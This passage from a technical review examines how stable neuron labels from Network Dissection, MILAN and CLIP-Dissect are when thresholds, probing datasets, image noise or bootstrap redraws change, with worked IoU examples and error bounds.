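With this rule, the average number of neurons per layer that kept their labels was between 309 and 331 in every model. That similarity is largely a product of the rule, because some neurons always score above their layer's mean, however poor the labels are. The rule can therefore hide a real difference between models, as Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge. They report that DINOv2 would stand out with more concepts under a fixed threshold, but that their analysis by category would not change. In that analysis, colours dominate the early layers, and objects and natural things dominate the later ones. Their analysis of models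 retrained for new tasks also stayed the same. They give no figures for the fixed threshold, so the size of DINOv2's lead is unknown.

This agrees with what Bau and colleagues report for the minimum IoU. The number of labelled neurons or concepts depends on the minimum, but broad comparisons can hold when it changes. Neither result shows whether a neuron keeps its label when the activation threshold changes, because the minimum score applies only after the method has chosen the label.

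### Why the activation threshold favours concepts of a certain size

Suppose a neuron is on for 1,000 pixels and a concept covers 100,000. Even if all 1,000 pixels lie inside the concept, the IoU is only 1,000/100,000, or 0.01, so the concept can never become the label. A concept of 1,000 pixels can reach an IoU of 1. In general, the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller region, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one:

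highest possible IoU = size of the smaller region / size of the larger region

For the overlap to exceed 0.04, the concept's area must therefore be between one twenty-fifth and 25 times that of the on region. If 0.5 per cent of the pixels are on, the concept must cover between 0.02 and 12.5 per cent of all pixels.

IoU depends on a concept's total area over the whole collection, not its area within one image. Broden gives every pixel one of 11 colour names, so an average colour covers about 9 per cent of all pixels. Scene labels cover whole images, but with 468 scenes, an average one covers about 0.2 per cent of the images with scene labels. An average texture, of which there are 47, covers about 2 per cent of the images with texture labels. The table shows the highest IoU that a concept of average size could reach at four activation thresholds. These values hold if the pixels where the neuron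 is on are spread evenly across these groups of images and each image has one scene or texture label.

| Pixels kept as on | Colour | Texture | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25 per cent | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.5 per cent | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Top 4 per cent | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

Even with a perfect match, an average colour cannot pass the minimum overlap of 0.04 at the strictest activation threshold, and an average scene can barely pass it at the loosest. This fits La Rosa and colleagues' remark that most of Network Dissection's labels in their experiment were scenes.

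Some neurons still earn colour labels at the usual threshold of 0.5 per cent, although a neuron passes for a colour of average frequency only if about 74 per cent of its on pixels are that colour. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons are colour neurons. With the top 4 per cent of pixels on, however, only about 13 per cent of the on pixels need to be that colour, and chance alone would give 9 per cent.

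To see how this can change a label, suppose a collection has 1,000,000 pixels, of which 10,000 show horses and 100,000 are brown.

| Pixels on | On and horse | IoU for "horse" | On and brown | IoU for "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (top 0.5 per cent) | 4,000 | 4,000/11,000 = 0.36 | 4,500 | 4,500/100,500 = 0.04 |
| 40,000 (top 4 per cent) | 9,000 | 9,000/41,000 = 0.22 | 30,000 | 30,000/110,000 = 0.27 |

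The label is "horse" at the strict threshold and "brown" at the loose one, even though brown accounts for 90 per cent of the on pixels at the strict threshold and only 75 per cent at the loose one. "Brown" scores lower than "horse" at the strict threshold because the 5,000 on pixels can cover at most a twentieth of all brown pixels.

### Looser thresholds in practice

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied the share of activations kept between 0.25 and 4 per cent in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They identified fewer objects when the threshold was stricter than 0.5 per cent. More neurons received general labels, such as colours and textures, when it was looser.

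Zhou and colleagues also followed two neurons across thresholds. One responds selectively to paintings and the other to horses, but at loose thresholds the best-matching concept for both is brown. They chose a threshold of 0.5 per cent because it shows what is distinctive about a neuron. This aim is reasonable, but it means the threshold partly determines what kind of label the method finds. Their results cover only the mix of labels in the layer and these two neurons, so they do not show how often a neuron keeps its label when the threshold changes.

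*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by the same group, defines the on region as the top 1 per cent of activations, double the share used in 2017. Its list of matched concepts still leaves out neurons with an IoU below 4 per cent. The larger share doubles the highest IoU that a large concept can reach, so the same neuron could get different labels in the two studies. The 2020 study also tests whether the neurons matter to the network, which IoU cannot show. Removing the four neurons most important for recognising ski resorts reduced accuracy on that class, and their labels named things typical of ski resorts.

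### Labels that combine several concepts

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5 per cent threshold and changed the concept set. Their method, Compositional Explanations, joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It starts from the best single concepts, adds one term at a time and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. They applied it to 512 neurons, using 1,105 basic concepts.

With up to ten terms, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some rise was inevitable, because the longer search also includes the shorter formulas. La Rosa and colleagues similarly warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. But longer formulas can also correct a label that is too narrow. Network Dissection labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU was 0.12 with three terms and 0.17 with ten. The ten-term formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football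 fields. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31 per cent to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. This figure applies only to the top 0.5 per cent of activations.

### Five activation ranges for one neuron

La Rosa and colleagues extended the search to the rest of the activations. Their method sorts a neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. For each range, it then finds the best formula of up to three terms, counting a pixel as on only if its activation lies in that range. Most of their results come from the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, using concepts from ADE20K.

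The table shows how the results change from the weakest range to the strongest. A "default label" is a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues also found default labels in every range of untrained networks, and they take such a label to mean that the neuron recognises nothing specific in that range.

| Range | Mean IoU | Share of the range's on pixels inside the label (per cent) | Ranges with a default label (per cent) | Predictions changed by masking the range (per cent) |
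|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54 | 93 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49 | 37 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33 | 1 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22 | 0 | 13.8 |

The IoU is highest in the activation ranges where the labels are least meaningful, because a formula that covers half of all pixels will overlap heavily with any large region. If a formula covered 54 per cent of the pixels and the range covered 34 per cent, and they overlapped only by chance, the IoU would be 0.26. A higher IoU in a lower range is therefore not evidence of a better label.

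Default labels are associated with activations near zero, which are not always the weakest. In ResNet-18 the weakest range is also the nearest to zero, because ReLU replaces negative activations with zero. La Rosa and colleagues repeated the count on a layer of DenseNet161 without ReLU, where activations can be negative. There the default labels were concentrated in the middle range (95 per cent), and only 5 per cent of the weakest and strongest ranges had one.

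Above the activation ranges that receive default labels, many neurons in ReLU networks follow a pattern that La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Weaker activations go with general concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones with more specific objects. Neuron 455 responds to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. By contrast, the labels for different ranges of neuron 368 include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

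La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic over the full activation range, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found in the top range. They call the count subjective. Part of the rise comes from each neuron now having five labels, any of which can mix unrelated things. If each label had a 31 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, 84 per cent of neurons would have at least one such label. The other 15 per cent or so of the inspected neurons had related labels in every range, so the choice of range would change the wording of their labels but not the general subject.

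### Two readings of a label that changes with the range

A change from "horse" to "brown" could mean that the label depends on an arbitrary threshold. It could also mean that the neuron responds strongly to horses and weakly to brown things, in which case each label is correct for its own part of the activation range.

La Rosa and colleagues argue for the second reading. They ran the formula search on 100 neurons with thresholds from the top 0.5 to the top 50 per cent of activations, then with ranges of the same sizes starting from the lowest activations. As the range widened, colours appeared more often as labels and objects less often. They reject concept size as the explanation because colours and objects have similar average areas, yet their frequencies as labels changed in opposite directions.

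That argument is weak, because IoU sums pixels over the whole collection. In Broden, an average colour appears in 59,250 images and an average object in 491, so colours are far larger in total even if the two cover similar areas within an image. La Rosa and colleagues also argue that lowering the threshold should help small concepts at least as much as large ones. This is true only until the on region covers the small concept, because every pixel added after that lowers its IoU.

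The comparison of the top and bottom ranges is more convincing. The ranges are equally wide but produce different mixes of label categories, so a range's position matters as well as its width. This result concerns the layer's labels as a whole, not individual neurons.

The last column of the table on the five ranges also gives some support. Masking the activations in any one range changed between 9.7 and 13.8 per cent of the network's predictions, and masking only the top 0.5 per cent changed 12.9 per cent, so the network uses much more than the activations from which Network Dissection takes its labels. This does not show that the labels for the weaker ranges are right, because masking even the weakest range, which has default labels, changed almost one prediction in ten.

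When La Rosa and colleagues used 10 or 15 activation ranges instead of five, many labels repeated, and fewer than about 30 per cent were new. If labels depended only on where the cuts fell, more of them should have changed.

The answer seems to depend on the activation range. For activations near zero, the label mostly reflects concept size, as the untrained networks show. In the upper three ranges in ResNet-18, default labels almost disappear and the second reading becomes plausible. Even in the strongest range, though, the average label accounts for only 22 per cent of the on pixels.

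A score that corrects for chance would help separate the two readings. La Rosa and colleagues list one, introduced by Harth, that subtracts a multiple of the overlap that a random active region of the same size would produce. If the multiple is one, a label that matches only because its concept covers a large area should score about zero.

Another approach avoids the activation threshold by starting from the concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) does this for language models, collecting a neuron's activations separately for texts about each concept. Most of the polysemantic neurons had a different mean activation for each concept, with limited overlap between the distributions. The horse neuron could be tested similarly by comparing its activations on horses, on brown things that are not horses, and on everything else. If the other brown things activated it less than horses but more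 than everything else, "brown" would describe its weaker responses. If they activated it no more than everything else, the "brown" label would be a product of the loose threshold.

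## Changing the probing images: another dataset, and added noise

A new set of probing images can change a neuron's Network Dissection label even if both cut-offs stay the same, because the images affect the activation threshold and their annotations supply the candidate labels. Dalal and colleagues used Google pictures and ADE20K photographs to test labels they had already chosen. Two other studies repeated the labelling, one with a second annotated dataset and the other with noise added to the images.

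### One network, two annotated collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first used 19,733 images from ADE20K, then 10,103 from Pascal, a collection of everyday photographs made for object-recognition contests. Both collections are part of Broden and have annotated objects and object parts.

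The paper compared only the 123 neurons, out of 512 in the layer, whose best label passed the minimum IoU of 0.04 on both collections. This leaves out about three quarters of the layer. Some of the excluded neurons may have received a label on only one collection, which is also a kind of instability, but the paper does not count them.

The main text reports that 60 of the 123 neurons received very different labels. The appendix, which lists every pair of labels, puts the number at 69. The conference slides by Ramaswamy and colleagues give 56 per cent, which matches 69. A count of the listed pairs gives this breakdown:

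| How the two labels compare | Neurons | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 24 | 20 |
| Two names for the same thing, such as "plane" and "airplane" | 8 | 7 |
| Related, such as "sea" and "water" | 22 | 18 |
| Very different, according to the appendix | 69 | 56 |

The researchers give no rule for "very different", and their judgements are not always consistent. They treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar but "car" and "bus" as very different. "Computer" counts as similar to "tvmonitor", but "desk" does not. A more lenient reader could move several pairs out of the last row, which may be why the main text gives 60. But most of the 69 pairs are clearly very different, such as "washer" and "bicycle" or "cradle" and "cat".

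Labels with higher scores were more stable. About a dozen neurons scored at least 0.08 on both collections, and only three of them received very different labels. The group is small, but it suggests that many of the changes affect labels that barely passed the minimum score.

Some ADE20K labels also seem to cover dissimilar neurons. Seven neurons got the label "pool table" with ADE20K, but with Pascal each got a different label: "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tvmonitor". Either all seven respond to pool tables and to something else, or "pool table" was only the best available match for neurons that have little in common.

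### Different images or different words

Switching from ADE20K to Pascal changes both the images and the list of candidate labels. For eight neurons, only the name changed, because ADE20K has "plane", "autobus" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "airplane", "bus" and "train". For the 69 neurons with very different labels, the appendix gives the IoU of both labels on both collections, which sometimes makes it possible to separate the two causes. The table shows five of these neurons.

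| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | stove | 0.064 | 0.005 | bottle | 0.029 | 0.163 |
| 185 | chair | 0.077 | 0.011 | horse | 0.014 | 0.153 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.064 | 0.079 |

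A word can have an IoU above zero only if the dataset has regions annotated with it. For neuron 126, both "stove" and "bottle" score above zero on ADE20K and Pascal, so Network Dissection could have assigned either label on either dataset. It assigned "stove" on ADE20K and "bottle" on Pascal. Since neither word is missing from either dataset, the change must come from the images or from how each dataset annotates them. At least 12 of the 69 neurons fit this pattern.

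The zero for "bus" on ADE20K, by contrast, is almost certainly due to naming, since ADE20K uses "autobus" instead and all nine neurons labelled "bus" on Pascal score exactly zero for that word. "Autobus" was among the candidates, as two other neurons received it as their label. For neuron 257, "tent" won with 0.042, so "autobus" cannot have scored higher than that, whereas "bus" scored 0.279 on Pascal. The missing name therefore did not cause this change either. The same reasoning applies to another ten neurons, which have a Pascal label of "bus", "airplane" or "train" and an ADE20K label that also occurs in Pascal.

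The images or their annotations account for the change in these two groups, which together make up 23 of the 69 neurons. For the other 46, the published scores are not enough to separate the two causes. For example, if Pascal has no regions marked "cradle", neuron 104 could not have kept its ADE20K label, however it responded to cradles.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the images while keeping the concept words fixed. They used TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations instead of as a single neuron, and learned directions separately from ADE20K and Pascal for 32 concepts that occur in both. The two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction. This supports the view that the choice of images matters even when the words stay the same. A direction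 learned on one dataset might still work on the other, because different directions can detect the same concept when many neurons carry overlapping information. The paper does not report testing this.

A clean experiment would label the same neurons with the same word list on both sets of images, and then with both word lists on the same images. This is hard with human annotations, because each annotated set of images comes with its own word list. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) avoids the problem by using a segmentation model, which can outline whatever concepts the researcher names in any set of images. Its method performs about as well as earlier ones on image sets with human annotations.

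### How a rare concept loses its label

The pattern for neuron 239 could appear even if the neuron behaved the same way on both collections. If a collection contains few examples of the concept that activates the neuron most strongly, weaker responses to other things fill the rest of the top 0.5 per cent.

Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to horses and less strongly to pool tables. Two image collections have 1,000,000 pixels each, and 5,000 pixels (0.5%) count as on in each collection.

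| | Many horses | Few horses |
|---|---|---|
| Horse pixels | 8,000 | 100 |
| Of these, on | 4,000 | 100 |
| IoU for "horse" | 4,000/9,000 = 0.44 | 100/5,000 = 0.02 |
| Pool table pixels | 0 | 6,000 |
| Of these, on | 0 | 2,000 |
| IoU for "pool table" | 0 | 2,000/9,000 = 0.22 |

In the collection with few horses, the neuron is active on every horse pixel, but "horse" scores only 0.02 and the label becomes "pool table".

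Some concepts differ in frequency between the two real collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20K images. If horses are similarly rare in ADE20K, the scores for neuron 239 are what we would expect from the example.

This also weakens the paper's argument against the possibility that a neuron responds to two unrelated things and each collection brings out a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only seven of the 69 neurons score above 0.04 for both of their labels on the same collection. But the neuron in the example responds to two unrelated things and would still fail this test in both collections. The score is also zero whenever a collection uses a different name for the concept, as ADE20K does for "bus". Many of the 69 neurons may therefore respond to both concepts they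 were labelled with.

Rarity does not explain every change. Chairs are common in both datasets, appearing in 16.7 per cent of ADE20K images and 13.5 per cent of Pascal images, but neuron 185's IoU for "chair" falls from 0.077 on ADE20K to 0.011 on Pascal. If the neuron detected chairs, it should have kept a reasonable score on Pascal. It more likely responded to something that accompanies chairs in ADE20K's photographs.

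### Random noise on the probing images

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, kept the same photographs and added random noise to them. They tested VGG16, an older convolutional network, trained to recognise the same 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its neurons with Network Dissection, using all of Broden, and with MILAN, using the 36,500 validation images from the network's own task. MILAN collects the images that excite a neuron most and uses trained language and image models to write a short free-form description of them, such as "vehicle windows".

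Pixel values in this study run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 typically shifts a value by about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the pictures look unchanged even when the standard deviation is 0.05.

The next table shows the share of neurons with a changed label in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, in per cent.

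| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection, all images noisy | MILAN, all images noisy | Network Dissection, a fifth noisy | MILAN, a fifth noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.02 | 6.1 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 0.03 | 10.4 | 35.9 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.05 | 17.6 | 41.8 | 4.5 | 16.2 |

The paper's abstract reports that noise of 0.02 can change the labels of up to 28 per cent of neurons in deeper layers, but that figure applies only to MILAN. For Network Dissection, the figure is 6 per cent. The paper also reports that adding noise of 0.05 to a fifth of the images changes around 5 per cent of Network Dissection's labels and 17 per cent of MILAN's. With noise of 0.02, those figures fall to 1.4 and 11.3 per cent.

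Earlier layers were more stable. Noise at 0.05 changed 0.8 per cent of the Network Dissection labels in conv3_3 and 6.1 per cent in conv4_3, against about 18 per cent in conv5_3. The type of noise also mattered. The figures above are for Gaussian noise, which has many small values and a few large ones. Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 12.5 per cent of the Network Dissection labels in conv5_3 at 0.02 and 41.6 per cent at 0.05, more than twice the Gaussian figures.

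MILAN is more sensitive, probably because it generates its description from a small number of top images, so a few swaps at the top of the ranking can change the text. Network Dissection adds up its overlaps over the whole collection, which averages out many small disturbances.

Deliberately designed perturbations disrupted the labels much more than random noise did. They changed the Network Dissection labels of more than 80 per cent of the tested neurons in the higher layers while altering fewer than 10 per cent of the probing images.

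### What counted as a change

The two methods produce different kinds of label, so Srivastava and colleagues counted changes differently. For Network Dissection, they counted any new term as a change, so a switch from "car" to "bus" counted as much as one from "car" to "bed". The percentages are consistent with a count over all 512 neurons in the layer (31 of 512 is 6.055 per cent, the exact figure in the paper), so the count may include neurons whose best IoU is below 0.04, which Bau and colleagues would have left unlabelled. Such weak labels could easily change without any loss of useful information.

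For MILAN, they compared the descriptions before and after the change with F1-BERT, a score that uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are and gives 1 for identical texts. A neuron counted as changed if the score was 0.642 or lower. The following examples come from the designed perturbations, which were scored the same way.

| Original description | New description | Score | Counted as changed |
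|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle windows | car windows | 0.942 | no |
| doors | wall | 0.858 | no |
| the top of round objects | circular shaped objects | 0.659 | no |
| containers | circular object | 0.638 | yes |
| blue areas in pictures | blue skies | 0.552 | yes |
| vertical lines | fencing | 0.327 | yes |

MILAN's count therefore excludes close paraphrases, but it does not reliably track meaning. It treats "wall" as a substitute for "doors", but not "blue skies" as a substitute for "blue areas in pictures". A fence is often a set of vertical lines, but "fencing" has the lowest score in the table.

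Srivastava and colleagues read 500 pairs of descriptions and set the cut-off at 0.642, where the number of pairs wrongly counted as changed equalled the number of changed pairs missed. These errors cancel out in a sample with the same mix of changed and unchanged descriptions. With very light noise, fewer descriptions really change, so wrongly counted pairs should outnumber missed ones. MILAN's 18.4 per cent at a noise level of 0.01 may therefore be too high.

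Under the strict rule, switching to a new image collection changed far more labels than adding faint noise. In the two-collection study, 99 of the 123 neurons (80 per cent) received a different word, or 74 per cent if we don't count the eight whose labels differ only in name. Gaussian noise changed at most 18 per cent of Network Dissection's labels in conv5_3. The studies used different networks, and the 123 neurons all had labels that passed the minimum IoU, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap.

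### Whether a changed label is a mistaken one

Adding noise to the images doesn't change the network's weights, so the neuron computes the same function as before. Its activations change because its inputs do. Network Dissection also recalculates the activation threshold on the noisy images, but keeps the same concept outlines. The new label therefore describes how the neuron behaves on noisy images, and that description may be correct.

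There are at least three ways in which a label could change:

- The noise weakens the neuron's response to buses, say, so that another concept really does fit its activations on the noisy images better. The new label is then correct for those images, and the old one is still correct for clean images.
- Two concepts had almost the same score, and a tiny shift in activations reversed their order. Neither label is much better than the other on either set of images.
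- The neuron's top images stay almost the same, but MILAN words its description differently.

Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by scoring the old and new labels on both the clean and the noisy images. If the old label scored clearly higher on the clean images and the new label clearly higher on the noisy ones, the neuron's responses would have changed. If the two labels scored nearly the same on both sets, the original label was never well determined. For random noise, the published tables give only the share of neurons whose labels changed and the average text similarity, which are not enough to show which explanation is right.

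There is a hint in MILAN's results that the noise weakens some responses. At a noise level of 0.05, the share of changed descriptions rises slowly as the proportion of noisy images grows, from 16.2 per cent at one fifth to 27.3 per cent at four fifths, and then jumps to 41.8 per cent when every image is noisy. The same jump appears at all five noise levels. If noisy images activate a neuron less, the remaining clean images would stay at the top of its ranking and keep its description from changing until no clean images were left. A difference in how the researchers set up the run with only noisy images could also produce this pattern.

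Even if a changed label is correct for the noisy images, that doesn't help someone who wants to use it. A person who reads that a neuron detects buses will apply the label to both sharp and slightly grainy photographs, because the two look the same. If the label holds for only one kind, that person will be wrong about what the neuron detects in the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations are valid only for images like those in the probing set, and they recommend choosing a probing set that resembles the network's training images. To estimate how closely ADE20K and Pascal resemble them, they retrained the network's final layer on each collection to reproduce the original scene predictions. This worked for 75.7 per cent of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7 per cent with Pascal, so ADE20K seems to be closer to the training images.

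That advice is sensible for a layer as a whole but can give a single neuron the wrong label. It would label neuron 257 "tent", which barely passes the minimum at 0.042. "Bus", the label from the less similar collection, Pascal, is the better description. It scores 0.279, close to the 0.30 that the best example neurons reached in the original Network Dissection paper. Neuron 257 probably detects buses, and ADE20K may have contained too few of them to show it.

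Neuron 383 is an easier case. On ADE20K, "bed" beats "curtain", which scores 0.064, by only 0.005. On Pascal, "bed" scores 0.010 and "curtain" scores 0.079. Anyone with both sets of scores would choose "curtain". Scoring reasonably well on two datasets is stronger evidence for a label than winning on one, and this comparison is possible whenever both datasets include the labels being compared.

### Newer methods and vision transformers

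No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either experiment with newer labelling methods or on vision transformers. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* mentions as a known limitation that explanations can depend on the probing images and the vocabulary, but does not test this. The analysis by Yan and colleagues, the closest recent work on stability, assumes that the probing images are independent draws from a single distribution, so it does not cover a switch from ADE20K to Pascal.

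The experiment with two image collections would be much easier to repeat with CLIP-Dissect, which takes the images and the word list as separate inputs. Dorszewski and colleagues could relabel their vision transformers using different photographs and the same word list, so that only the images changed.

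## Redrawing the probing images many times

Yan and colleagues tested how much a neuron's label depends on which images happen to be in the probing set. They kept the network, the labelling method and the concept set fixed, and relabelled each neuron 100 times on random redraws of the same image collection. They call this procedure Bootstrap Explanation, after the bootstrap, a statistical technique for estimating from one sample how much a result would vary between samples.

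### How a redraw works

For each run, the researchers pick images at random from the probing set, putting each one back before picking the next, until the redraw is as large as the original. Some images come up several times and others not at all, so a redraw of a large set contains about 63 per cent of the original images. The researchers run the labelling method on the redraw and record the neuron's label. After 100 runs, they collect labels, starting with the most common, until those labels account for at least 95 of the runs.

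Suppose the runs for one neuron gave these labels:

| Label | Runs won | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 70 | 70 |
| street | 15 | 85 |
| car | 9 | 94 |
| bus | 4 | 98 |
| road | 2 | 100 |

The set has four labels because the first three cover only 94 runs. With a threshold of 90, three would be enough. Two runs picked at random would agree about 52 per cent of the time, which is label stability in the narrow sense used in the first section.

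Yan and colleagues define a label's probability as the share of runs that produce it. This is the chance that another redraw of the same images would produce that label, not the chance that the label is right.

The method works with any labelling technique. Its 100 redraws take less than 100 times the original computation because the network processes each image only once. With CLIP-Dissect, the 1,198 Broden concepts and a ConvNeXt-Base network, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the 100 redraws another 65. With the list of 20,000 English words, the activations took 278 seconds and the redraws 349. Yan and colleagues attribute the longer redraws to CLIP-Dissect's score, which is slow to compute for long lists.

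### Stability on three networks

Yan and colleagues applied the method to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base. Network Dissection needs an activation map, which a transformer does not produce, so they arranged the transformer's patch activations in a grid according to each patch's position in the image.

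The table shows the average share of runs in which a neuron received its most common label, and the average number of labels needed to cover 90 per cent of the runs.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, share of runs | 66.9 per cent | 51.2 per cent | 53.7 per cent |
| Network Dissection, share of runs | 79.2 per cent | 91.3 per cent | 27.8 per cent |
| CLIP-Dissect, labels in the set | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
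| Network Dissection, labels in the set | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

Network Dissection produced both the most stable and the least stable of the six results. On ViT-B/16, neurons got their most common label in about ten of every eleven runs, but on ConvNeXt-Base they did so in just over a quarter of runs.

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses information about where in the image a neuron responds. But the method also uses such information on ConvNeXt-Base, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps few Broden concepts fit the ConvNeXt-Base neurons well, leaving many candidates with almost the same low score. The IoU scores would show whether this is right, but Yan and colleagues do not report them. They also do not say whether their averages include neurons whose best IoU is below 0.04, which Network Dissection would normally leave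 unlabelled.

The averages don't show how stability varies between neurons. An average share of 79 per cent could mean that every neuron keeps its label in about 79 runs, or that 70 per cent of the neurons never change and the other 30 per cent get their most common label in only 30 runs. In the second case, most labels would be safe to use, and the redraws would show which ones.

The shares also count only labels with identical wording as matches, so near-synonyms lower them. This probably affects CLIP-Dissect's 20,000-word list more than the Broden concepts, because the makers of Broden merged synonyms. In the ResNet-50 examples, CLIP-Dissect gave abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", while Network Dissection mostly gave concrete ones.

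### The 100 images behind a CLIP-Dissect label

CLIP-Dissect's score is also sensitive to redraws because it uses few images. Oikarinen and Weng give a weight of 0.998 to the image that activates the neuron most. The weight falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th image and is zero for the rest, so 100 images determine how well a word fits the neuron, however large the probing set is. If a redraw treats repeated images as separate ones, its top 100 contains only about 63 different images, some counted two or three times.

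The fixed number 100 also complicates another experiment by Yan and colleagues, who labelled ResNet-50 neurons with CLIP-Dissect using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Neuron 2's label was "merchandising" at one size, "slogan" at another and "signage" at the other two. Neuron 20's label was "sculpture" at one size, "reptiles" at another and "python" at the other two. The researchers conclude that labels become more accurate with more images, as their theory predicts.

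Two examples cannot establish that, and a larger sample does more than reduce noise here. If the researchers kept the default weights, the score used a different part of each neuron's activation range at each size:

| Probing images | Share of them that the score uses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 50,000 | 0.2 per cent |

With 100 probing images, even images that don't activate the neuron count towards its label, whereas with 50,000 only the very strongest responses count. Enlarging the probing set therefore has much the same effect as raising the activation threshold, and that alone could change a label.

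### How far a score can be from its true value

A score calculated on a probing set is an estimate of the score that researchers would get from an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the difference between the two scores. They assume that the concept set is finite, that the images are independent draws from one distribution, and that the score lies between 0 and 1.

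The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far a proportion in a sample can be from the true proportion. For a single concept, the error exceeds r with a probability of at most δ. A method that compares many concepts has many chances to be unlucky, so the researchers divide δ by the number of concepts, |C|. This gives

r = √( ln(2 × |C| / δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of images that affect the score. For accuracy, n is the whole probing set. For IoU, it includes only the images that show the concept or turn the neuron on. (The paper's table of formulas defines these quantities as shares of the probing set, but the derivation in the appendix requires counts.)

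With 500 such images, 1,198 concepts and a risk δ of 5 per cent, the calculation is

r = √( ln(2 × 1,198 / 0.05) / 1,000 ) = √( 10.78 / 1,000 ) = 0.104

The next table varies the number of images and the number of concepts, with the same risk.

| Images that affect the score | 1 concept | 1,198 concepts | 20,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.104 | 0.117 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.058 |
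| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 50,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

Halving the error takes four times as many images.

The chosen concept's true IoU can be lower than the best concept's by up to twice the error limit. Suppose the best concept has a true IoU of 0.30 but scores 0.20 on the sample, while another has a true IoU of 0.11 but scores 0.21. Both estimates are off by 0.10, which is within the limit, and the method picks the second concept, whose true IoU is 0.19 lower. With 500 images, the possible shortfall is 0.208 for 1,198 concepts and 0.233 for 20,000.

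These shortfalls are about five times the IoU of 0.04 at which Network Dissection accepts a label. If a neuron's best concept has an IoU of 0.06, which is typical, the chosen label could have no overlap with the neuron and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee is informative only for a neuron with a much better match. If the best concept had an IoU of 0.30, the chosen label would have an IoU of at least 0.09.

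Hoeffding's inequality is conservative for low proportions, because it allows for the worst case, a proportion near one half, where estimates vary most. For a true IoU of 0.05, an exact calculation with the same 500 images and 1,198 concepts puts the limit on the error a little under 0.05 instead of 0.104, so the error could still be almost as large as the IoU.

To reduce the guaranteed shortfall to 0.04, a researcher would need about 13,500 images that affect the score. If the neuron is active or the concept is present in 5 per cent of the probing images, the researcher would need about 270,000 probing images in total.

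Neither labelling method in the experiments fits the formula exactly. Network Dissection adds up pixels, and neighbouring pixels in one photograph are not independent draws, so its effective sample is much smaller than its pixel count. CLIP-Dissect's score is a logarithm that can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Yan and colleagues could not derive a formula for this kind of score, so they measured its error by simulation. The error shrank at about the same rate as in the formula, roughly halving when the sample quadrupled.

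They also simulated choosing a label. In each of 1,000 trials, they generated a neuron and 1,000 concepts with known true scores, picked the concept with the best score on a sample, and compared it with the true best. The gap between the two shrank at the predicted rate as the sample grew, and was smallest for accuracy.

### Longer concept lists

The number of concepts enters the formula through a logarithm, so it has little effect on the error. Going from 1,198 concepts to 20,000 raises the error by 12 per cent. Using about 26 per cent more images would cancel the increase.

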